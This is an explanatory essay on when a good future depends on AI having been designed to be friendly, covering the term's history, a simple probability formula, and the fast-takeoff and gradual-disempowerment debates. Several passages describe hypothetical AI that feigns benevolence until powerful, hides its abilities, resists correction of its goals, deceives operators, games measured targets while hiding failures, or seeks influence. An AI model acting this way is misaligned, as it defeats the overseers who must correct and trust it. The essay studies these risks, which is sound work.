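# Friendliness-needing events: when a good outcome depends on AI having been designed to be friendly

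## What it means for an event to need friendly AI

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose final goals, and the behaviour they lead to, are good for humans. The term excludes AI that is harmless only because it is weak or because people supervise it. A friendliness-needing event is a possible future event in which AI has so much power that its values determine whether things go well for humans, and those values are unlikely to be good unless people design them to be. The phrase is rare and has no known author. After more than two decades of debate, researchers still disagree about whether any such event is coming, and much of the case for working on friendly AI ahead of time depends on the answer.

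### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length text from a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, used "Friendly AI" for AI systems that act to benefit humans and not harm them, and that are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term described the AI's conduct and left the mechanism open, so an AI did not need a copy of the human instinct for friendship if it acted in ways that a human would roughly call friendly. He added that designers could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such solutions would fail once AI improved far past the human level, and that they could not assume anyone would be able to constrain it by force.

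He defended this with a comparison to a toll bridge. Someone making a cautious forecast of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He thought friendly AI called for the engineer's kind of caution, because an AI that stays friendly while it has the power to rebuild the physical world will probably also make a friendly traffic controller, but a friendly traffic controller might not stay friendly if it had that power.

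Later definitions moved away from conduct. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) defined friendly AI by its motives, which had to be benevolent and stay so while the AI improved itself. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate took place, defines friendly AI by its results, as a superintelligence that produces good outcomes rather than harmful ones. (A superintelligence is an AI smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.) The idea of a friendliness-needing event depends on the difference between these two definitions.

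By the end of 2014 the people who had promoted the term "friendly AI" were dropping it. The Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* a MIRI staff member reports that drafts of its research agenda still said "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but said "aligned AI" by 20 November. Between those dates the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, called for AI that is provably aligned with human values. The same staff member remembers Russell suggesting the word to MIRI, but Russell later told someone who asked that he had not coined the name, so its origin remains unclear. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda on 23 December. The agenda included *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein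 2014), which called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", close to what "friendly AI" had meant.

The new word, "alignment", spread much further than the old one had. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another forum post, traces its spread through the founding of the Alignment Forum in July 2018 and the publication of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces a call for papers for a special track on AI alignment at AAAI-26, a large academic AI conference.

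The term "alignment" has also come to be used more loosely. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* recounts that the language model GPT-3 could do many tasks but had learned only to continue text, so its makers needed alignment techniques to turn it into a product that followed instructions. Many researchers now use "alignment" to mean roughly this kind of work. The essay separates intent alignment, in which an AI behaves as intended, from value alignment, in which it acts in accordance with someone's values. A translation app needs only intent alignment. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, stays closer to the original concern by asking how people can avoid losing control of superintelligent AI and still get its main benefits. Most friendly AI research is now called alignment research, but much alignment research would be worth doing even if no friendliness-needing event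 ever occurred.

### Three conditions

An event needs friendly AI when three conditions hold together:

1. AI has the power to settle the outcome for humans.
2. People cannot correct the result afterwards.
3. Good values do not arise in AI by default.

The power in the first condition may belong to one system or to many that push events in the same direction. Yudkowsky's 2001 text comes close to the first two conditions in a table that compares a futurist's cautious assumptions with the ones he wanted for friendly AI. The futurist assumes that an AI works within the existing economy and balance of power, so it has to cooperate with humans to succeed, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that the AI has advanced nanotechnology of its own, which would create an imbalance of power in which the usual reasons for cooperating might no longer apply. The futurist also assumes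 that someone can shut the AI down if the first version goes wrong, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a first version with no unrecoverable errors. The first condition can hold without the second, since an AI may do enormous damage and still leave people able to switch it off, rebuild and try again.

In the third condition, "by default" means under ordinary development, in which companies build what sells and nobody makes a special effort to give AI values that would stay good once it was out of human control. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this default is bad because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and humans are using resources that an AI could take. Being artificial would not give the AI the fairness or compassion to share. They conclude that most goals would put a superintelligent agent at odds with people and give it reasons to deceive its operators and resist repair.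 In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) argue that greater intelligence would not necessarily make an AI more moral, since a search for the best means can serve any end and clever people are not reliably good.

These arguments show that good values are not guaranteed, but they leave open how likely such values are in the systems people will actually build, because developers do not pick goals at random from all possible goals.

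The third condition also leaves room for an AI to have good values that nobody designed. Yudkowsky's glossary has separate entries for an AI that was designed to be friendly and an AI that is currently friendly, and he allowed that the second might come about by accident. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules. Yudkowsky wrote that when Lenat first switched it on, the only safeguard was that runaway self-improvement was impossible. If it had been possible, a good outcome would have depended on friendliness that nobody had planned.

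### The design gap and the outcome gap

A little arithmetic makes the idea easier to handle. The formula is an original simplification and does not come from the friendly AI literature.

Suppose that the event happens. Let v1 be the probability that the AI's values are good if people deliberately designed them, and v0 the probability that they are good if people did not. Let g1 be the probability of a good outcome for humans if the AI's values are good, and g0 the probability if they are bad. Suppose also that design affects the outcome only through the AI's values. The probability of a good outcome is then:

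with design: v1 × g1 + (1 − v1) × g0 = g0 + v1 × (g1 − g0)

without design: v0 × g1 + (1 − v0) × g0 = g0 + v0 × (g1 − g0)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves the amount by which design improves the odds:

**need for friendliness = (v1 − v0) × (g1 − g0)**

The design gap is v1 − v0, and the outcome gap is g1 − g0. Suppose, for illustration, that v1 = 0.8, v0 = 0.3, g1 = 0.9 and g0 = 0.1. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 with design and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 without it. The difference is 0.4, which equals the design gap of 0.5 times the outcome gap of 0.8.

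Because the formula multiplies the gaps, a wide gap cannot make up for a missing one. Two people may agree that AI's values will decide everything and still disagree completely about friendly AI research, if one of them expects ordinary product development to produce decent values. The first two conditions make the outcome gap wide. The third keeps v0 low, but the design gap is wide only if deliberate design also works. If v0 is 0.05 and the best available research raises it to 0.07, the formula gives a very small number for what may be the most dangerous situation, because it measures how much design would help.

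The formula's weakest assumption is that design affects the outcome only through the AI's values. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that when a company calls a model aligned, it is relying on its own judgement, without convincing proof. If such claims persuade people to give AI control sooner, then design work changes how much power AI has as well as its values, and the formula overstates the benefit. The formula can also understate the benefit, because research on an AI's goals may help people recognise a bad system before they trust it, which improves the outcome even if the attempt to design good values failed.

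### Four cases

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by searching through enormous numbers of positions. It was better than any human at chess, but nothing outside the game depended on its goal. If IBM had built it to lose, the result would have been a bad chess computer. Here g1 and g0 are the same, so the outcome gap and the need for friendliness are both zero, which shows that ability alone does not meet the first condition.

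A faulty trading system is harder to dismiss, because it does have power. Suppose an automated program sends a flood of mistaken orders and loses its owner a fortune in a single morning. The exchange can halt trading, the owner can cut the connection, and courts and regulators can sort out the losses over the following years. The harm is real but people recover from it, so the case does not meet the second condition. It also does not count because the program was pursuing the goal its owner gave it, but badly. An AI can fail to do what people want because it does not know how. Testing and an off switch would have helped here, but better values would not have fixed the bug.

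The early writers had an intelligence explosion in mind. As Yudkowsky and colleagues recount, I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find still further improvements. The pace of such an explosion depends on two opposing effects. Every advance makes AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest advances come first, and later ones may take more work and yield less. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected the first effect to be stronger, partly because by the time the software was written, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is called takeoff. In Yudkowsky's 2001 table, a slow takeoff lasts months or years and a hard one lasts weeks or hours. "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff inside a single project.

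If a takeoff happened this way, the first two conditions would very probably hold. The project's AI could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others combined, before anyone outside the project understood what was happening. The third condition does not follow, because speed by itself does not make an AI's values bad, though it removes the chance to notice and correct bad ones. The illustrative figures above, with their outcome gap of 0.8, are for such a case, and someone convinced by the scenario might well put g0 below 0.1.

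Now suppose that no such leap occurs, and companies and governments instead hand decisions to AI one at a time over several decades because it makes them faster and more cheaply. They start with customer service and logistics, move on to investment, hiring and procurement, and eventually hand over much of policing and administration. This stretches the word "event", but the conditions can still come to hold. In the early years people can take any of these decisions back. Later they may lack the skills, income and political influence to do so, and *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* raises the possibility that people who give an AI control may be unable to get it back. The third condition takes an unusual form here, because each system may do just what its owner intends. The essay warns that AI could end up aligned with institutions such as companies, which care about profit and not fundamentally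 about people. Intent alignment would then succeed everywhere, but the economy would still run on values that are not good for humans.

The slow handover also shows why need is a matter of degree. Suppose the design gap stays at 0.5. Early on, when people can still correct most mistakes, g1 might be 0.9 and g0 might be 0.8, so the need is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If g0 later falls to 0.1 while g1 is still 0.9, the need is 0.4, though it may never have jumped on any one day. Yudkowsky's 2001 advice to AI companies was also graded. He thought that no commercial system of the time was likely to threaten humanity, and he recommended a level of friendliness that matched a system's intelligence, computing power and capacity to improve itself. But he thought that once an AI could resist changes to its goals, it had to treat those goals as possibly mistaken and treat what its programmers told it as evidence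 about the right ones.

### Is the idea circular?

A sceptic can object that if "friendly AI" means AI that leads to a good outcome, then a good outcome depends on friendly AI by definition, and we learn nothing about the future by saying so.

The objection succeeds against the LessWrong definition. If good values are whatever values produce a good outcome, then g1 is 1 and g0 is 0 by definition, and the outcome gap is 1 for every possible AI, including Deep Blue. This makes the definition useless for telling events apart, because a chess computer meets the test as fully as an intelligence explosion.

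The remedy is to define friendliness by the AI's goals rather than by outcomes. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with Deep Blue. Nobody can inspect the computer and tell that it will beat Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, they argue, people may be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do without being able to guarantee the outcome. The 2001 design already defined friendliness by goals. According to the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* entry, friendliness is the AI's only top-level goal, and the AI values everything else, including self-improvement, only as a means to it.

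Under this definition of friendliness, g1 and g0 are again matters of fact. A friendly AI can fail through ignorance, bad luck or defeat by a stronger rival, so g1 may be well below 1. Similarly, g0 may be well above 0, because an AI with bad goals can be too weak to do harm or can find that dealing honestly with people serves its goals.

Goals are also a better guide than behaviour in the situations at issue. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because people who saw through it would destroy it. Until then, its behaviour would look the same as a friendly AI's. Defining friendliness by goals does make it harder to check a claim that an AI is friendly, because goals are harder to observe than behaviour.

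A rough boundary between friendly and unfriendly AI is enough for sorting events, even though the definition contains the word "good" and people disagree about what is good for humans. Yudkowsky guessed that at least 95 per cent of people would call it unfriendly for an AI to exterminate humanity to solve a mathematical problem, and he asked that any definition be precise enough to separate friendly AI from, for example, an AI that values cats. Finer disputes about the good life seldom affect whether an event needs a friendly AI, though they do affect which friendly AI people should want.

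### Where the disagreement lies

Ben Goertzel (2010) summarized the case for alarm in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*. According to this argument, if someone builds an advanced general AI without a provably friendly design, it will probably go through a hard takeoff and probably become a superhuman system whose values do not lead it to keep humans happy or in existence. Goertzel agreed that the reasoning makes sense if one accepts the premises, but he did not accept them. Most of the dispute since then has been over the same premises, with different people rejecting different ones.

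Those who expect one AI to gain power suddenly think that the event is likely and that both gaps are wide. In a conversation from October 2013 that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky said that civilisation "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own" and that he did not particularly expect this to change. He was in effect claiming that v0 is low and will stay low. Others think that slow change can make the outcome gap just as wide, so that the event is likely even without an intelligence explosion. A more sceptical group, including the economist Robin Hanson, doubts that any AI will hold enough power for its values to decide the future. If they are right, either the event is improbable or the outcome gap is narrow because other people and machines keep each AI in check. A final group accepts that AI will have that power but thinks the design gap is narrow. They expect ordinary development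 to produce good values, so that v0 will be nearly as high as v1 and a special research programme will add little.

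## The view that one AI will gain power suddenly and its values will decide the future

Yudkowsky and MIRI have defended this view for longer than almost anyone else. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson on their shared blog, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that foom was likely and that it would let the AI quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

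The argument is a chain of five steps: AI starts to improve AI, one project pulls far ahead, its AI gains a decisive advantage, the AI's goals become fixed, and the AI shapes the world to suit those goals. There is a good deal of argument for some steps, but others rely mostly on the step before for support.

### AI improves AI

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky explains the first link with a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year collects the same amount every year, and one who reinvests it earns interest on the interest. If y is the total return, t is time and m is the rate, then:

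interest spent: y = m × t

interest reinvested: dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(mt)

He argued that whatever did the improving had so far stayed roughly constant. Natural selection improved brains, and then brains of a nearly fixed design improved science and technology. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would change the improver too. He expected this self-improvement either to stall or to become too fast for humans to follow, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it between the two. He called that narrow possibility the "soft takeoff keyhole".

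Self-improvement can peter out. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, gets a single boost when run on its own code and never improves again. Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought that both were far too weak to keep improving, and that the real jump would come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to revise the theory as well as the code.

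A process can miss the keyhole and still give people years to react, as a slightly more general equation illustrates. (Yudkowsky did not use this equation.) Let dy/dt = m × y^p, where y is now the AI's ability and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The doublings get slower if p is below 1 and faster without limit if p is above 1. Only p = 1 gives steady exponential growth, which is why the keyhole looks infinitely thin. But if the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 10 years when p is 1, about 14 years when p is 0.9, about seven and a half when p is 1.1, and about two years even when p is 2.

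One commenter under the post made a related complaint, that the equation can't be used to predict speed until someone estimates m. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate the path of a takeoff, because real progress includes jumps and bottlenecks and the loop would amplify them. He replied to another sceptic that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. The distinction is fair, but someone still has to estimate the keyhole's size, and he offered only an intuition about it.

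His other reasons for expecting a jump do not depend on the loop. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans build civilisations. He thought this "lightly suggests" a threshold at which a few final changes make a mind far more powerful. He also described an AI improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. Suppose it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rented a great many, and got 10,000 times the computing power. Even if this made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger hardware. A successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas early human brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

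In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom call such spare hardware a computing overhang and suggest it could let copies of the first human-level AI quickly outnumber people. Their scenario assumes that software is the bottleneck. Companies now train their best models with as much computing power as they can get, which leaves less idle, but the machines that train a model can then run many copies of it.

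### One project gains a decisive advantage

The second link depends heavily on the first. A leader three months ahead of its nearest rival will finish before the rival starts if the jump takes three weeks, but the same lead gives little advantage if the jump takes three years. The second link also depends on rivals being unable to buy, copy or steal the leader's improvements during the jump. Hanson directed most of his objections at this idea of a local jump.

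*The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger and Howe, 2025), argues for the third link. Bensinger and Howe ask readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. These scientists would do about 190 years of thinking in a week. Bensinger and Howe expect such a nation to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

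They first describe that week as two hundred years of scientific progress, then concede that experiments take time, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster does not make shopping a hundred times quicker. They answer that a fast thinker would prepare thoroughly and run few tests, as designers of space probes do, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes because experiments on small things run quickly. They add that it would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. All this is plausible, but the size of the lead depends on how much of the speed advantage would remain after waiting for experiments, which they do not estimate.

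### Its goals become fixed and the world follows

An AI can fix its goals only if it has some. Bensinger and Howe argue that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since both require an agent to adapt its plans whenever it meets obstacles. Their example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which keeps working towards a win whatever its opponent does, without needing desires or feelings. Companies want AI that they can trust with long projects to have the same persistence.

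Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the next step in the argument the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and preserving their final goals. An AI with goal A judges every option by how well it serves A, including a proposal to replace A with B. Such a change would nearly always serve A badly, so the AI has a reason to prevent it. Developers can correct an AI's goals while it is weak, but once it can resist, it will try to keep whatever goals it has at that point.

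An AI that wants to keep its goals may not succeed. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that an AI that builds a better successor faces the same problem with the successor that people face with the AI. It might slow down for that reason, or its goals might drift as it rewrites itself. Whether its goals drift or stay the same may not matter much for humans, because they would not control drifting goals either.

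The last step in the argument is the competition for resources that Soares and Fallenstein described. Bensinger and Howe expect an indifferent superintelligence to treat humanity roughly as builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site. They argue that comparative advantage, the economic principle that even an agent who is better at everything can gain from trade, does not rule this out. Trade stops being attractive, they say, when the stronger party gains more by taking the weaker one's resources, just as people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

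The reply works if the AI cares nothing for people, but an AI that cared about them slightly might leave some alive, since it would give up very little by doing so. One critic raised this possibility in the discussion below the essay but still considered it a very bad outcome, because AI would control nearly everything else.

### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent AI would not necessarily have good goals, so a future decided by its values would not necessarily be good. In Bostrom's version, which he states with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

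Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a site that explains ideas in AI and mathematics, argues for the thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens offer someone a fortune to bring about some pointless result. If an intelligent person could work out how to do it for the money, an agent that wanted the result for its own sake could be at least as good at it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use tiny titanium cubes as their example in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A person who has to sell cubes to feed a family does not give up when they realise that cubes are boring, and neither would an AI whose actions followed its calculations about making cubes. The AI could pass an ethics exam and still make cubes, because knowing which action is best would not move it to take that action.

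This is a good argument for a limited conclusion. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for inferring from "a superintelligence could have bad goals" that "it probably will". Yudkowsky and Soares do not make that inference in the supplement, where they write that the thesis does not cover how hard it is to give an AI any particular goal. Orthogonality therefore allows v0, the chance of good values without deliberate design, to be anywhere between zero and one.

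### A near miss can lose most of what matters

The second premise about values lowers v0. Human values are complex, in that no short description captures everything people care about. Yudkowsky has also long argued that they are fragile, so that a future shaped by goals that don't include human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. These are separate claims, because a future missing some details of a complex set of values could still be worth a lot.

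His example of fragility is boredom. An AI with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and fill the universe with copies of it, which nearly everyone would think a waste. The trouble comes from combining a small error with enormous power, because an AI that strongly optimizes for the values it has will sacrifice anything it was not told to value. A weaker AI, or one that left people room to make their own choices, could have the same gap in its values and do little harm, so fragility depends partly on the earlier links in the chain.

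Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that copying present human values exactly would also be a mistake. If the ancient Greeks had built their values into machines that then took control, slavery might have lasted forever. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggest giving an AI a procedure for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. The designer would then have to get the procedure right instead of listing every value.

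Even a perfect description of good values would be useless without a way to put it into an AI. Bensinger and Howe regard instilling the values as a more basic difficulty than describing them. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting a neural network's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different sets of goals could produce the same good scores. Bensinger and Howe compare this to natural selection, which favoured only passing on genes but produced people who care about sweet food and still want it now that they can make junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that the goals easiest to instil by present training methods are complicated, strange ones that nobody intended.

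*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, points out a weakness in the analogy. Natural selection could not aim human motives at the idea of genetic fitness, whereas today's AI systems must learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early in development. An AI can understand a concept without caring about it, as the titanium example shows, but already having the concept makes it more likely that training will build the AI's motives around it. The claim that ordinary training nearly always misses its target therefore rests on an analogy, and the case for a very low v0 depends on that claim more than on orthogonality or fragility.

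### Why there would be only one try

Most engineers learn by letting things fail. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could do this with superintelligence. They divide the future into the period before any AI, or group of AIs, could kill everyone and the period after. Researchers' methods have to work in the second period, but they can be tested safely only in the first.

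They compare this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by first letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it could seize power. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they need to worry about, and a smarter AI might notice differences between a false opportunity and a real one. The supplement also addresses the suggestion that several superintelligences could police each other. That scheme would also have to work the first time, and having more than one AI does not make any of them care about people.

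*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes, without saying so, a sharp threshold between AI that is not superintelligent and AI that is. Commenters on *The Problem* had the same dispute. One defender of the essay compared AI to a dragon that someone raises in a city. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, it eventually becomes strong enough to burn the city down, and the owner then has to rely on experience with a small dragon to control a large one, with no chance to practise. A critic agreed that some risk always remains but denied that failure is therefore likely. The critic argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a pessimist has to explain what about the new conditions would make the old methods fail. The critic accepted that they might fail if the AI was already working against its developers, because its good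 behaviour in tests would then not be evidence of anything.

The defender answered with a hypothetical case in which two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over, and researchers have seen early signs of twelve and imagined another six. The defender doubted that safety methods would survive the remaining six. Nobody knows the true numbers. Another participant thought that three years with roughly human-level AI, before anything vastly smarter existed, would make a takeover look about three times less likely, because people could study those systems and use them for safety work.

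The dragon comparison shows that slow progress still leaves a last step that nobody can rehearse. The claim that people will fail at that step is separate, and it is much easier to believe if the step is sudden.

### From building friendly AI to stopping

In 2014 Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote that giving an AI human values was challenging but perhaps possible, and recommended more technical research. By January 2024 MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent human extinction. The *April 2024 Newsletter* reported that public communication and policy had become MIRI's top priority, though MIRI would still support some technical work. MIRI had grown a little more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

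*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) made the same case to the general public. Adler's review stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible, but worry about the lack of repeated tries. Bensinger and Howe also expect that safe designs exist in principle, but think finding one could take several generations of researchers. They do not believe a well-funded crash programme would solve this, because too few people can tell a sound solution from a fatal one, and many have an incentive to oversell their own. They ask governments to build an "off switch" first, by tracking the specialised hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance on how to shut it down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty for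 this purpose. MIRI (2026) was still warning in May that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

### How wide the two gaps are

On this view, the outcome gap is almost as wide as it can be. An AI with good values and a decisive advantage could protect people from nearly every other danger, so g1 is close to 1, while one with bad values would take what people need to live, so g0 is close to 0. The design gap is also very wide if "design" means the work of a mature science. If, for illustration, g1 is 0.95, g0 is 0.02, v1 is 0.9 and v0 is 0.02, the need for friendliness is 0.88 × 0.93, or about 0.82 out of a possible 1.

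Under the 2025 arguments, those figures are unchanged, but no one will have a mature science in time. Bensinger and Howe report that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. That puts the chance of a good outcome below 10 per cent, even with current alignment research. If g1 is close to 1, v1 for that research must be below roughly 0.1, and the design gap cannot be wider than that. With v1 at 0.05 and the other figures unchanged, the formula gives 0.03 × 0.93, or about 0.03. The fragility of value helps to explain the drop, since it makes a near miss as bad for careful designers as for careless ones. On this reasoning, a long halt would help by giving researchers time to raise v1.

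A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. If alignment is easier, v1 would be higher, and perhaps v0 too. If a misaligned AI might fail to overthrow humanity, g0 would be higher. The third question may matter most for the sudden version of the argument, because a few years of strong but beatable AI would give people their best chance to learn what they need before the one try.

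## The view that slow change can also make AI values decisive

Other researchers expect that no single project will leap ahead, but still think AI's values could decide the future. They picture many AI systems with many owners, gaining power over years or decades because people keep handing them work.

### Growth without an explosion

An early version of the argument appears in the comments on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), a LessWrong post that Kaj Sotala co-wrote. Sotala and his co-author accepted that trying to build a provably friendly AI, as the Singularity Institute hoped to do, might be the right gamble if a hard takeoff was certain to follow the first general AI. Without that certainty, they favoured rougher safety methods. A 40 per cent chance of finding a method that is 40 per cent safe gives a 16 per cent chance of safety, while a 10 per cent chance of finding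 a perfectly safe method gives only 10 per cent.

Vladimir Nesov, one of the commenters, replied that even after a very slow takeoff, AI with badly understood goals would have control in the long run. He added that such AI would not help anyone develop friendly AI in the meantime, because people cannot debug a system without knowing what it should do, or ask it to solve a problem they cannot state. When someone asked whether he meant that slow AI would eventually explode in capability, he answered that it only had to grow into a global power strong enough to threaten humans. His claim that it would not help is the weaker one, because Sotala's post had already suggested that people could run tests on slow, limited AI or use it to help with safety research.

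Nesov thought that humanity could lose its values even without AI in the usual sense. A whole brain emulation would be a program that copies one person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. Emulations would start with human values, so nobody would have to design values for them, but competition could change which values survived. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) summarises Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy made up mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. If one emulation in a thousand cared only about work, and employers copied it so eagerly that its numbers doubled each year relative to the rest, it and its copies would make up about half the population after ten years, even though no individual mind had changed.

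Another participant objected that gradual drift would feel more like changing our minds than losing our values, much as people now care less about honour than the ancient Greeks did. Nesov replied that he was judging the future by a fixed standard and did not care how it came to fall short. Hanson expects descendants' values to drift with or without AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's example of slavery shows that a fixed standard needs some room for moral progress. But in the case of the copied workers, no one has been persuaded to change their mind.

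### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well when someone can quickly measure the results. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no one can quickly measure whether it succeeded.

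Christiano expected machine learning to widen this difference. A police force, for example, can measure complaints and how safe people say they feel. AI that improves those numbers may begin by preventing crime and end up hiding failures and discouraging complaints. For a while people will notice such tricks and choose better measures. Eventually the checking will become too complex for them and they will automate it too, but the automated checker will also have a measurable target. By then any large reform will have to overcome millions of systems pursuing simple goals. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

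Christiano also worried about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well. He didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default. Selecting systems that seem harmless would make seeming harmless the best way to gain influence.

These systems gain by being useful while society can still recover from a failure. That changes once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. He thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It might also come quietly, when a military leader gives an order and finds that the automated forces ignore it.

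Christiano described all this as what happens if people fail at intent alignment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if they succeed at it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by boycotting a company, and partly because these institutions need people in order to function. They think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

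A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because someone pays for her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, by default most of the money will no longer go to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want.

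Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But even an oil-rich dictator depends on human police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI could remove that restraint too by replacing them.

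Ideas used to depend on people to survive and spread, so a belief that ruined every community that held it tended to die out. AI can now produce and pass on ideas itself. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts went into the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI could easily reproduce it.

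Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution rescues a failing one, the rescue can simply move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder of two possible results the paper describes, people stay comfortable while their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards nothing. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

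### When correction stops being possible

The second condition for a friendliness-needing event can be met without anyone noticing, as in this example with invented figures. In an imaginary country, AI takes over another 5 per cent of essential work every year, including growing food, running the power grid and staffing the ministries. Each system does what its owner asks. People who lost a job within the past five years could go back to it, but after that their skills and equipment are gone. The country needs at least 60 per cent of its essential work done to keep everyone fed and warm.

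| Year | Work people still do | Work they could do if AI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 13 | 35% | 60% |
| 14 | 30% | 55% |

In year 5 the government could switch off every AI system, and the country would get through the bad recession that followed. In year 10 it still could, but a general strike would now stop only half the essential work, so voters have lost much of their power to make the government act. Year 13 is the last year in which the country could survive a complete shutdown, though nothing unusual happens that year and the shops are full.

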